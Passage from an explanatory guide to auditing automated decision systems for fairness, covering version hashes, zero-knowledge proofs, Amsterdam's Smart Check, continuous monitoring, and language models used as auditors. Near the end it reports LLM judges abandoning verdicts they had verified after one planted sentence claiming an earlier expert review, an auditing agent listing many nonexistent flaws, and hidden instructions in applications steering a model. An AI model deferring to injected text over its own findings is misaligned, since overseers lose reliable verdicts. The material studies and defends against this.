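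The method works poorly for small groups. In the hate speech data, the smaller group made up 8% of the pool, and the detection rate stayed below 3% even with 50 check questions. A company can also falsify answers across the whole pool. Only the check questions connect the pool to what ordinary users get, so the auditor needs plenty of them.

### Recording versions and sampling live decisions

Even honest answers describe the system only on the day of the audit. A yearly audit, such as New York requires, may cover a version that the vendor replaces a month later. *Fairness Auditing* (Verma, Manisha and Gujar, 2026) proves that testing more cases reduces how far a company could later widen the gap without contradicting its audited answers, but that an audit with a limited budget cannot rule out such a change.

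**Version hashes** are the easiest way to detect a change. A hash is a short string that software calculates from a file. Changing a single character of the file produces a different hash, and finding another file with the same hash is practically impossible. The auditor records the tested version's hash in the report, and anyone with access to the live system can later calculate the live version's hash and compare the two.

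The auditor should hash the model file, the cut-off score, the prompt, the settings and the code that prepares each application, because all of them affect decisions. In the hiring tests by Karvonen and Marks, changing only the prompt brought back gaps. An employer that rents a language model cannot hash the model itself, but it can record the developer's version name and rerun a fixed set of test cases every week. If the answers shift, the developer has probably changed something.

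**Sampling from live logs** tests whether the company used the recorded version. The auditor draws past decisions at random, runs the same inputs through the audited version and compares the results. If 1% of live decisions differ from what the audited version would have produced, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The company has to keep the full inputs for this to work, and it could edit them before the auditor arrives. A simple way to check for edits is to ask some applicants for their own copies of the application and decision.

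**Unannounced tests** do not rely on the company's records. The auditor sends cases through the ordinary application page and can later use them, with the answers received, as check questions. But the auditor may see only a rejection, not the score behind it, and made-up applications waste recruiters' time. Some systems, such as a court's risk tool, have no public page through which to test them.

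### Proving a property of a secret model

A company may refuse to let an auditor run the audited version, because the model is a trade secret. A *zero-knowledge proof* lets the company show that a statement about the model is true without revealing the model. The process has three parts:

1. **Commit.** The company publishes a *commitment* to its model. Like a hash, this fixes the model without revealing it, so the company cannot substitute another one later.
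2. **Prove.** The company calculates a result, such as the gap in selection rates on an agreed set of cases, and produces a proof that it used the committed model and did the calculation correctly.
3. **Check later decisions.** When the system assesses a real applicant, the company can produce another proof that the decision came from the same model.

In many proof systems, the software turns each step of the calculation into an equation between polynomials. If the company made a mistake or cheated, the two sides of an equation would differ at almost every point, so checking a few random points is enough to expose it. Extra random numbers hide the model's parameters. Checking a proof usually takes seconds or less, but producing one takes far more computing than running the model.

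The table compares five systems. They prove quite different things, so their speeds are not directly comparable.

| System | What the company proves | Model tested | Time or cost of proving |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairProof (2024) | One person's decision does not depend on a protected attribute | About 100 parameters | 1.17 minutes per decision on average, for German credit data |
| ZkAudit (2024) | The model came from certain training data, and an agreed calculation gave a certain result | Small image classifier | $108 for a calculation on about 1,000 images |
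| OATH (2024) | The gap in real decisions is below a limit | Logistic regression, a simple scoring formula | About 83 minutes to check 7,600 decisions |
| FairZK (2025) | An upper limit on the gap, calculated from the model's parameters | 47 million parameters | 5.7 minutes |
| PANDA (2026) | Small changes to one input do not change the decision | 2.9 million parameters | 5 minutes |

**Proofs about one person.** *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) gives each applicant a certificate with their decision. It guarantees that changing a trait such as gender would not have changed the decision, even if the applicant's other details had been slightly different, and it states how large those differences could be. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) proves similar statements for much larger models with a system called PANDA.

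Neither kind of certificate measures the gap between groups, so everyone could receive a good certificate even if the model discriminates through a proxy such as a postcode.

**Proofs about training.** *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which a company commits to its training data and model, then proves that training on those data produced the model. Anyone can then request a further calculation, such as the demographic make-up of the training data. The $108 is the cost of such a calculation on a set of flower photographs, not on data about people. Proving the training costs extra, and the method does not detect manipulated training data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, describes proofs of training as substantially harder than proofs of single outputs.

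**Proofs about live decisions.** *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) comes closest to an ordinary audit of outcome rates. The company first commits to its model and proves that the gap in outcome rates between groups is below a limit on data it has chosen. Each customer then gets a signed decision, and the customer's software sends the auditor a hash of the inputs and the decision as a receipt, which does not reveal the customer's data. Later, the company proves that the gap across all recorded decisions is below the limit. The auditor draws a random sample from each group, and the company must prove that each sampled decision matches its receipt and came from the committed model.

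If the company misstates the gap by *e*, and the auditor samples *s* decisions per group, the chance of detection is at least

1 − (1 − *e*/2)^*s*

With 3,800 decisions per group, a one-point misstatement would go undetected about five times in a billion. This is far more reliable than using 20 check questions, because the auditor can verify thousands of decisions without knowing the answers beforehand. Customers waited only about a quarter of a second for a decision, and the auditor can run the slow part later without involving them.

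The guarantee holds only if customers' software sends the receipts and nobody creates fake customers or colludes with the company. The system also needs each customer's protected attribute, which many companies do not have. Its standard version reduces the gap by giving each group a different cut-off score. American law forbids this for employment tests, so an American employer would need a version with a single cut-off.

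### A valid proof of a poor measure

*FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) calculates a "fairness score" from the model's parameters and a few statistics about the population, such as the average difference in income between two groups. The score is an upper limit on the gap in selection rates. The proof is much faster because it avoids running the model on thousands of cases. For a model of similar size, Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate of 115 days for OATH, compared with less than six minutes for their own system.

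The limit is very loose. A gap cannot be larger than 1, which would mean that the system selected everyone in one group and nobody in the other, but the scores of the models tested for fairness ranged from 1.17 to more than 2,000. One neural network that predicted income had a true gap of 0.138 and a score of 98.37. Another had a true gap of 0.007 and a score of 54.79. A company could publish a valid proof of either score, and the reader would learn nothing definite about the gap.

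Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the limits are loose. They suggest comparing a model's score with those of public models of the same design, since fairer models scored lower in their tests. But they trained only three models of each type per data set, which is too few to show that the ranking is reliable. An auditor should ask what the proved number means before asking whether the proof is valid. The same applies to a proof about any badly chosen measure, such as how well the hospital software predicted cost.

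A model can pass a cryptographically valid audit on data its maker knew in advance and still fail on new data, as Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) show in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*. They therefore recommend test data that are independent of both the model and its training data.

### Secure hardware and the choice of method

Proofs are still too slow for most audits of large language models. Zhang and colleagues cite a system that needs about 15 minutes on graphics processors to prove one output of a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, proving the results for 1,000 job applications would take more than ten days on the same equipment.

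Secure hardware is much faster. Some processors can run a program in an isolated area that even the computer's owner cannot read or alter, and then sign a statement identifying the program. An auditor can compare this statement, called an *attestation*, with the hash of the audited version. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes this for language models that help to assess grant applications, so that an applicant or appeals board could check which model was used. An attestation does not show that the model judged the application properly. It would still be valid if, for example, the applicant had hidden instructions to the model in the text.

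Secure hardware also requires the auditor to trust its manufacturer, whereas a zero-knowledge proof relies only on cryptography. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge audits for occasional audits on request where no party will trust another. For systems that make decisions constantly, it instead recommends proofs on a sample, or secure hardware if everyone involved trusts the manufacturer.

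For a cooperative employer, version hashes and a sample of live decisions are a more practical start. They need no special equipment and will catch the ordinary case in which someone updated the system and forgot to tell the auditor. Whichever method the auditor uses, the records also have to be complete. If a company sends some applicants through a second system that keeps no logs, every hash, proof and attestation for the first system can be valid without covering those applicants. The auditor should therefore compare the number of logged decisions with an independent count, such as the number of applications received.

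## Monitoring decisions after launch

Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to choose which welfare applications to investigate. It passed the city's main fairness test before launch, but in live use the gaps between groups reappeared in the opposite direction.

### What happened to Smart Check

Journalists from three newsrooms investigated the model with the city's cooperation. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the statistics, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) recounts the project's history. The city ran the journalists' tests on its own records and gave them only totals, so the journalists' results depend on the city's honesty and care.

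Smart Check scored each application on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and flagged scores above 0.56. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided obvious proxies such as postcodes. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations.

The city measured fairness by the share of all applicants in a group whom the model wrongly flagged. It chose this measure because an investigation is a burden on an innocent person, since investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes. Before launch, the city ran the model on about a year of recent applications and had experts re-examine the flagged ones, without consequences for the applicants. It also measured its caseworkers' errors, which few organisations do.

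| | More likely to be wrongly flagged, by nationality | More likely to be wrongly flagged, by sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model, before launch | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, before launch | Little difference | Men |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The original model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. To correct this, the city changed the weight each past case had in training. For non-Western applicants, it gave less weight to cases in which the applicant had made serious errors and more weight to the rest. It did the reverse for Western applicants. This nearly closed the gap, but Lighthouse Reports found that it widened the gap between parents and people without children.

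The pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications in 2023. According to the journalists, the model flagged more people than the old process did, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. The city's summary on openresearch.amsterdam says the model "appeared to perform better" and that false positives fell. The journalists' account is better supported because they had the pilot's error counts, while the summary gives no figures. But Lighthouse Reports says the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, which would rule out a direct comparison, while Pulitzer Center describes a person reviewing each application in parallel.

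The city called its bias analysis of the pilot inconclusive, which is plausible for a sample of this size. Suppose half the applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men and 18.3% of the women. The women's rate would be 22% higher, but chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 8% of the time.

Nobody has established why the gaps reversed. More than half of the training cases had been worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. A cut-off chosen using this data could easily be too low for ordinary applicants. That would explain the extra flags, but not why they affected Dutch people and women more.

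In November 2023 the alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the project because the city could not rule out that the model discriminated. By then the city had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 on a consultancy. Its entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, marks the model as out of use. But the entry, last changed in September 2025, still says that the model treats groups more equally than the old process and picks out cases better than staff do. It does not mention that the pilot put both claims in doubt.

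### Why a tested system changes in use

**The applicants change.** Suppose a model flags 60% of claims with errors and 10% of correct claims in both group A and group B. If 10% of each group's claims contain errors, the model flags 15% of each group's claims. If a change in the benefit rules then confuses people in group B, and the share of their claims with errors rises to 20%, the model flags 20% of group B's claims. The difference in flag rates, called the demographic parity gap, is now 5 points, although the model is the same and its error rates are still equal for both groups. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves that, under this kind of change, measures based on error rates stay the same while the demographic parity gap can change.

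A change in outside conditions can also make a system look fairer. *Fairness Drift* (2026) studied property tax assessments around Chicago. In the southern suburbs, a measure of inequality between cheaper and more expensive homes improved by nearly a fifth within one assessment cycle because the housing market changed, although no assessed value did. An auditor who compared results only before and after a new model could credit the model with that improvement, or find that the model had little left to improve.

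**Staff change how they work.** Recruiters may start to trust a ranking they used to check, or learn which entries raise a score. Discrimination can also move to another step. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) cites a study of ride-sharing platforms that had changed what drivers see before they accept a request. Researchers no longer found discrimination in which requests drivers accepted, but they found it in which rides drivers cancelled afterwards.

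**The software changes.** *Auditing a Moving Target* distinguishes two ways a rented language model can change. In *version drift*, the provider keeps the model but alters its safety filters, default settings or infrastructure. In *product drift*, the provider replaces or withdraws the model, sometimes redirecting requests to another one. Rerunning a fixed set of test cases can reveal either kind of change. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026) warns that a method for comparing gaps before and after an update can give more definite verdicts but also more wrong ones.

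**Data change upstream.** A model may depend on records that another department keeps. The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom (2025) gives the example of someone who was once too wealthy to qualify for benefits but no longer is. If the municipality has not updated its records, the algorithm rejects a valid claim.

Accuracy on a monitoring dashboard can fall even when the model has not got worse. In *Which Loans, Not How Many*, Xu (2026) examined models that predict which American mortgage holders will repay early. Xu kept each month's actual loans and number of early repayments, but redrew at random which loans were repaid early, holding the relationship between score and outcome fixed. For a model retrained every January, this reproduced 78% of the month-to-month variance in accuracy from 2004 to 2015, and 70% from 2016 to 2025. The 95% intervals are wide (57–100% and 48–100%), but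 most of the variation would probably have occurred even if the relationship between score and outcome had never changed.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

A city discovers errors only in the claims it investigates, and a bank sees repayment only from the people it lends to. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that tests of credit models on approved applicants misrepresent how accurate and fair the models are for all applicants. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that a bail tool can look more accurate than it is if the people kept in jail would not have reoffended.

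Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups, A and B, claim a benefit, and 100 claims in each group contain errors. The city can investigate 200 claims. Because of past practice, its model picks 160 claims from group B and 40 from group A, and within each group its choices are no better than random.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with errors | 100 of 1,000 | 100 of 1,000 |
| Claims investigated | 40 | 160 |
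| Errors found | 4 | 16 |
| Errors found per 1,000 claims | 4 | 16 |
| Errors found per 100 investigations | 10 | 10 |

If the city counts every uninvestigated claim as correct, group B seems to make four times as many errors. A model retrained on those records will keep sending investigators to group B, and a monitor that uses the same records will show that 80% of known errors came from there, as the model predicted. The last row would reveal the mistake here only because the model selected people at random within each group. Real models don't select at random, so the people they pick in one group may differ from those they pick in another.

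Random checks can break this loop. The city picks some claims by lottery, whatever their score, and investigates them the same way as the others. With 200 random checks in each group, it would expect to find about 20 errors in each, and the 95% interval for the difference in error rates would be about 6 percentage points either way. That is precise enough to rule out a difference as large as 16% against 4%, but not one of 3 points.

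How many errors are missed by replacing some of the model's choices with random checks depends on how good the model is. If investigations find errors in 25% of the cases the model selects and 10% of randomly selected cases, moving 400 investigations from the model's choices to random checks means finding 60 fewer errors and investigating 60 more people whose claims were correct. If the model is no better than chance, random checks find just as many errors.

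A lender can test its refusals by lending to randomly chosen applicants whom it would normally refuse. If it lends to 200 of them and 30% default at an average loss of €4,000, it loses €240,000, less the interest from the 140 who repay. The 60 borrowers who default are worse off too. A court cannot easily run the same kind of test, because it would have to release randomly chosen defendants whom it would normally detain.

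Where random checks are too expensive or harmful, an auditor can use a model to estimate the missing outcomes, as *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) describes. But a model trained only on accepted people may be wrong about rejected ones, so the auditor should calculate how much such errors could change the result. The gap in selection rates can be measured without the missing outcomes, because the organisation knows whom it selected.

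### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

Monitoring repeats a test many times, but an ordinary significance test limits the chance of a false alarm only for a single test. If an employer tests the data on each month's new applicants at the 5% level, and the program treats everyone equally, the employer still has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year and a 95% chance in five years.

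Someone who keeps checking an ordinary p-value will eventually get a significant result even if nothing is wrong (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026, *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*). Adding each month's data to the earlier data and testing the total slows this problem down but does not remove it. A paired test with early stopping has the same problem, but it ends at some point, while monitoring may continue indefinitely.

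One fix is to make each test stricter than the last, for example by halving the threshold every time. The total chance of a false alarm then stays below 5%, but the tenth test has a threshold of about 0.005%, so a gap that opens late would have to be very large for the monitor to detect it.

### A test that can run continuously

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, treat the audit as a series of bets against the claim that two groups have equal rates. The auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1. Each time a decision arrives from both groups, the software multiplies the stake by

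1 + *λ* × (*a* − *b*)

where *a* is 1 if the program selected the person from group A and 0 if not, *b* is the same for group B, and *λ* is the size of the bet. The software has to choose *λ* before it sees the decisions. With *λ* = 0.25, the first five pairs might go like this:

| Pair | Group A | Group B | Multiply by | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Selected | Rejected | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 | Selected | Selected | 1 | 1.25 |
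| 3 | Rejected | Selected | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| 4 | Selected | Rejected | 1.25 | 1.17 |
| 5 | Selected | Rejected | 1.25 | 1.46 |

The auditor raises the alarm if the stake reaches 20. When the groups have equal rates, the bet is fair, so the stake averages 1 at any point. If the stake reached 20 in more than 5% of such audits, an auditor who stopped betting at that moment would average more than 1, which is impossible in a fair game. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 1 in 20, however often the auditor looks and however long the monitor runs. To limit that chance to 1%, the auditor sets the alarm at 100.

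If the program selects 50% of group A and 30% of group B, a constant bet of 0.25 takes roughly 90 pairs on average to reach 20. With rates of 50% and 40%, it takes about 320. The actual method starts with a bet of zero and adjusts it after each pair, betting more when past results show a consistent gap and changing the bet's sign if the gap favours group B.

Few auditors require a gap of exactly zero. To allow a tolerance of, for example, 5 points, the software runs two bets, one for each direction of the gap, and subtracts 0.05 from the difference each time. The alarm level for each bet is 40 instead of 20, because there are two chances of a false alarm. The method can also reweight data that are not a random sample, as long as the auditor knows how likely each kind of person was to be included.

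Chugg and colleagues compared betting with ordinary tests on credit, census and insurance data. Repeating an uncorrected test produced far too many false alarms. Correcting the test by making it stricter each time fixed this in stable conditions, but the corrected test usually took longer than betting to detect a real gap. In one experiment, where they replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps, betting kept its false alarm rate within the limit, while even the corrected test sometimes exceeded it.

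The method may miss a gap that opens and closes quickly. A long fair period can also shrink the stake. With a constant bet of 0.25 and selection rates of 50% in both groups, the stake would typically fall to about 0.04 after 200 pairs, and would then have to grow 500-fold to raise an alarm. The adjustable bet reduces this loss. If the auditor wants to compare error rates instead of selection rates, the bets can use only data on people whose outcomes are known, which brings back the problem of selective outcomes.

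Later work extends the method in several directions:

- **Restarting.** Xu starts a new calculation every month and raises an alarm when the results from different starting months cannot all be true. This detects a late change faster, but false alarms can come as often as once every 20 months on average. A mortgage model left unchanged after 2015 set off the alarm in April 2018.
- **Error rates.** *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) uses betting to check whether a model's errors stay below a limit as the population changes in unknown ways.
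- **Few queries.** *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) combines a tolerance with a restricted number of queries.
- **Cases chosen along the way.** Zhou and colleagues let the auditor pick each new case in the light of earlier results, and sometimes reached a conclusion with as few as 20. They warn that passing such an audit means little if the auditor is bad at finding weak points.

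Monitoring cannot guarantee that a system will stay fair. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), a survey of these methods, concludes that fairness is easy to measure over a finite run of decisions but impossible to measure over an infinite one without assumptions about how conditions change.

### Monitoring the people who review decisions

Smart Check was only supposed to advise. Under the plan in the Algorithm Register, one employee would check whether a flagged application needed investigating, another would investigate it, and a third would make the final decision. The city also planned training against *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a computer's output too much.

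Auditors have to measure whether such reviewers remove bias. Amsterdam's caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction from the original model. Staff at the Dutch student grants agency added a much larger disparity than the formula had produced, while doctors using the American health score corrected only a little of its bias. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a semi-automated recruitment system at Barcelona's public employment agency, found overall parity but substantial disparities between stages, groups and sectors. It attributes such outcomes partly to human discretion. These cases give no reason to assume that human review will fix a biased model, though they do not show that reviewers always make things worse.

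A monitor should record the model's recommendation, the reviewer's decision and the final outcome separately. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 applications from each of two groups. Reviewers clear 40 of the flagged applications in group A and 20 in group B, so the city investigates 60 from group A and 80 from group B. An audit of the model alone would show equal flag rates, although the city investigates applications from group B a third more often.

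The reviewers could be right if more of the flags in group A were mistakes. The auditor can check this by giving a random sample of the files to a second reviewer who sees neither the flag nor the first decision. The auditor hides the flag because a reviewer who knows about it may look harder for a problem. If the check shows that 50 flags in each group were mistaken, the first reviewers let at least 10 needless investigations go ahead in group A and at least 30 in group B. The first reviewers also often produce the outcomes later used as "right answers" for retraining the model. Amsterdam admitted that its label, "investigation-worthy", was open to subjective interpretation.

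When the city stopped Smart Check, it went back to the caseworker process that its own tests had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. It promised a report on human bias in that process, but by June 2025 had postponed it several times. Monitoring is still needed after a model is stopped, because the same applicants still need decisions.

### How monitoring backfires

**People ignore the alarms.** An employer that runs a betting test on each of 200 jobs, with the alarm at 20, can still get false alarms because it runs so many tests. After investigating a few, staff may stop looking. The Bonferroni correction would raise the alarm level to 4,000, but real gaps would then take nearly three times as long to detect. Someone with the power to suspend the system should also have to respond to each alarm within a fixed time. Amsterdam had made preventing unintended discrimination a condition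 for continuing its project, and the alderman ended the project when it could not meet that condition.

**The organisation loosens the threshold.** *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) tested CUSUM, a common alarm that adds up how far a gap exceeds a limit over time, on 21 combinations of model and data. Nine triggered the alarm within two steps of launch because attempts to make the models fairer had never brought the gap below the limit of 0.1. A manager could silence all such alarms by raising the limit, without helping any applicants. The original limit was not especially strict. In one of the seven cases that never triggered an alarm, the simulated gap grew from 0.01 to nearly 0.13 but did not stay above 0.1 long enough to trigger one. An auditor should record the limit before launch and, if anybody changes it, report results under both the old and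 new limits.

Monitoring increases surveillance, because comparing groups requires data on race, sex or disability, and random checks subject more people to scrutiny. Amsterdam's Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and advocates that opposed Smart Check, said about 3% of applications were fraudulent. At that rate, about 97 of every 100 random checks would fall on people who had committed no fraud. A city can reduce the burden by first checking documents it already holds and contacting the applicant only if it finds a discrepancy.

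Collecting more data on each person can also spread false alerts unevenly. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) calculates how many characteristics a surveillance system can monitor before false alerts make it unreliable. The limit is 1,400 for a group with a 0.5% chance of a match on each characteristic, and 350 for a group with a 2% chance. A system that monitors 700 characteristics would therefore be reliable for the first group but produce too many false alerts for the second, and a single figure for the whole population would not show this difference.

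## Using language models as auditors

Audits and monitoring produce more documents, logs and alarms than most teams can read, so auditors have started to give some of the work to language models. The jobs differ enough that good results on one say little about another. A model may:

- read an auditee's documentation and decide whether it meets a legal requirement
- write and run tests
- judge single outputs, such as whether a customer service chatbot followed the rules
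- investigate as an *agent*, which means that it runs code, opens files and chooses its own next step

### An agent audit, step by step

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested an agent on models whose faults they knew. They trained eight models to predict how stroke patients would fare, and made three copies of each with one planted flaw per copy. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then audited all 32 models three times each:

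1. The researchers tell the agent what the model predicts, for whom, and what each input means. They ask it to explain the model and list its problems.
2. The agent writes code that sends invented patients to the model and reads the predictions. It cannot see the model's parameters or any real records. A typical audit took 12 rounds of code and 16 minutes.
3. It returns a formula that imitates the model and a list of problems in a fixed format. For each one it gives the group or input affected and, where relevant, the cut-off and the size.
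4. A separate program tests every reported problem on the audited model, using rules that the researchers fixed before the first run.
5. A person reads the findings that survive. The study stopped at step 4, but the paper recommends this order.

The agent found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. Its three runs on each model always agreed, so this amounts to finding 23 of 24 flaws, with a 95% interval of 80% to 99% for the detection rate. Most of the flaws were large, and a typical one turned a predicted risk of 50% into 27%. The one flaw the agent missed was the smallest of its kind.

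False findings were a bigger problem. Of the 1,089 reported problems that the program could check, 60% failed the check. Most of these described something real but small, such as a step that would move a 50% risk to about 54%. The rest, 15% of all checkable reports, described something the researchers could not find in the model at all. The agent listed at least one problem in 21 of its 24 audits of models with no planted flaw, and its lists for those models were longer, averaging 17 problems against 10 for models with a planted flaw. When the agent found a planted flaw, it nearly always listed it first. For models without one, the first item passed the check in only 6 audits, so an auditor cannot assume that the top item is serious.

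The researchers wrote a short script that found all 24 flaws, and none of its reports failed the check. They knew which three kinds of flaw to look for, but the agent's prompt named the same three. The study therefore does not show how well an agent finds a kind of flaw that nobody has described to it.

Wang, Bianchi and colleagues come closer to addressing that question in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), although they audited tests of AI systems rather than decisions about people. Their agent found 14 of 21 defects that the maintainers of one test had fixed independently. Of its 24 findings, 58% matched one of those fixes. But the maintainers' list was incomplete, and when the researchers checked 11 further findings by hand, 8 were correct.

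### Reading documents against the law

*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) is the main test of how well language models assess compliance from documents. It uses 120 extracts from technical documentation for fictional high-risk systems, such as credit scoring and exam monitoring, each written to show compliance with one article of the EU's AI Act. A language model wrote the extracts because real ones are rarely public. Three legal experts rated each extract from 1 (very unlikely to comply) to 5 (very likely), and the researchers compared the experts' median rating with ten language models' ratings.

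The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated 113 of the 120 extracts within one point of the experts' ratings. The weakest, OpenAI's o3 mini, rated 54% of the extracts higher than the experts did and 2% lower, so an auditor using it would get many false passes. Telling GPT-4o, another lenient model, to be harsh made it less lenient, but its ratings agreed less with the experts' overall.

The experts also disagreed with each other, and gave one credit-scoring extract ratings of 1, 5 and 5. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier. Current ones may well do better, but their assessments would still be based only on what the provider chose to write down.

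Agreement with experts also does not show that a model applied the law. In *Verdict Without the Rule*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested this by changing the rule while keeping the case the same. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B gave the right verdict in 91% of cases with the real rule. Its verdict changed in only 6% of cases when they deleted the rule, 10% when they replaced it with one from another field, and 8% when they changed "must" to "must not".

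Part of the explanation is that the facts alone made the answer clear in many cases. In the few cases where deleting the rule made a correct verdict wrong, substituting another rule changed the verdict at least 73% of the time for every model tested. The prompt also cut each rule off at 300 characters, which may have removed the part that mattered. On a set of contract questions, the same model's verdicts changed 32% of the time. Auditors can easily run this test on their own tools. If the verdict is the same without the rule, a person should check whether the rule supports it.

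In *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026) put 110 questions about the AI Act to three general assistants and five purpose-built ones. They found that being purpose-built did not by itself guarantee better answers.

Another approach is to turn the law into fixed tests. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) does this for the AI Act with 43 criteria and publishes every threshold. The thresholds reflect its developers' own reading of the Act, but an auditee or a regulator can see them and object.

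### Writing tests and judging outputs

The ManpowerGroup hiring audit described earlier uses language models to write matched CVs and fixed code to calculate the results. Errors can enter when a model labels each CV by sex, age, disability and so on, because the software fills in a neutral label whenever the model fails to give a valid one. A disabled candidate could then count as non-disabled, which would tend to shrink any measured gap, so an auditor should report how often the software filled in a label.

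Second, Yashwant and colleagues check whether the writing model has accidentally changed a candidate's qualifications by comparing the ranking scores of the two CVs. But the audit uses the same scores to measure bias, so a difference between them could come from either a biased ranking program or a badly rewritten CV. To tell which, the auditor needs to compare the qualifications themselves.

Leaving the statistics to fixed code is sensible. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) describes a system that does this and uses a language model only to write up the results. When the system's developers gave a model the raw data instead, the report was wrong about how much of an effect passed through an intermediate variable.

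A language model used as a judge can agree with a human expert on most cases even when the expert would fail many of those it passes. For *CXBench* (2026), a test of customer service agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and a human expert each decided whether 120 records followed the required process. They agreed on 106 (88%), but the expert failed 10 of the 33 records that the model passed (30%). The developers had used the same records to refine the judge, so it might do worse on new ones.

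*CompliBench* (2026) plants rule violations in conversations and tests whether language models detect them. The models penalised acceptable replies and missed real violations, mostly because they misjudged which situations a guideline covered.

### Judges that defer to an earlier verdict

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a judge is harder to mislead when it has tools to check the facts. Four language models judged whether other AI agents had completed tasks such as moving a database, and each judge could run code and inspect the result. The study took each judge's majority verdict over three runs, then repeated the runs with one added sentence saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion.

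That sentence led a judge to reverse up to 40% of its correct verdicts. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved but still failed the work. Even a remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work reversed about one in ten correct verdicts.

The two Claude models in the study changed their verdicts more often in runs where they had investigated longer. In 67% to 75% of their harmful changes, they had reached the right conclusion in their own reasoning before deferring to the note.

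This matters for compliance audits because an auditee's file often includes an earlier review that found no problems. False claims of success did less damage than false claims of failure in four of the five sets of tasks, but they still overturned correct verdicts. A one-line warning not to trust earlier reviews cut one judge's harmful changes from 18% to 5%, but also cut its corrections of wrong verdicts from 30% to 12%. An auditor can avoid the problem by removing earlier conclusions from the file and comparing them with the model's verdict afterwards.

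### Why more judges add little

Suppose a system has 100 faults and each judge misses 20 of them. If the judges' mistakes are unrelated, two judges will both miss about 4 faults, and three will all miss about 1. But if 15 of those 20 are faults that every judge misses, a panel of any size will miss at least those 15.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far real judges share their mistakes. Nine language models from seven developers decided, for 1,000 pairs of sentences, whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. With *k* judges and an average correlation *r*, the number of independent votes that would carry the same information is

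*k* ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*] = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

A hundred such judges would be worth about 2.5 votes.

The nine-member panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. On a second set of sentences, the panel was right 77.7% of the time, and its best member 84.2%. When all nine members agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

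Using models from different developers barely helped. Errors correlated at about 0.44 between models from the same developer and 0.39 between models from different developers, and a panel with one model from each developer was worth only 1.9 independent votes. People often disagree about these sentences too, but the result was about the same (2.0 votes) on a task with definite right answers. The models tested are no longer current.

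### When the auditor cannot review everything

Even an accurate auditor misses bias in decisions it doesn't review. Arslan (2026), in *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias*, simulated a disaster in which language model agents allocated scarce hospital beds and other agents audited the decisions. Patients came in pairs that differed only in one trait, such as nationality or religion, and the study counted a pair as biased if the two patients got different outcomes. In some runs the auditors could review every decision, and in others only one per time step. A follow-up kept the limit of one per time step but put the riskiest decisions first, which it defined as refusals and decisions whose stated reasons mentioned a protected trait.

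The counts below follow from the published percentages.

| | No limit | One review per step | One per step, riskiest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased pairs | 38 | 32 | 24 |
| Reviewed | 38 (100%) | 21 (66%) | 22 (92%) |
| Caught | 31 (82%) | 18 (56%) | 19 (79%) |
| Caught, as a share of those reviewed | 82% | 86% | 86% |

With limited capacity, even a perfect auditor would have caught only 66% of the biased pairs. Reordering the queue recovered most of the lost coverage, but the rise in the share caught, from 56% to 79%, was not statistically significant.

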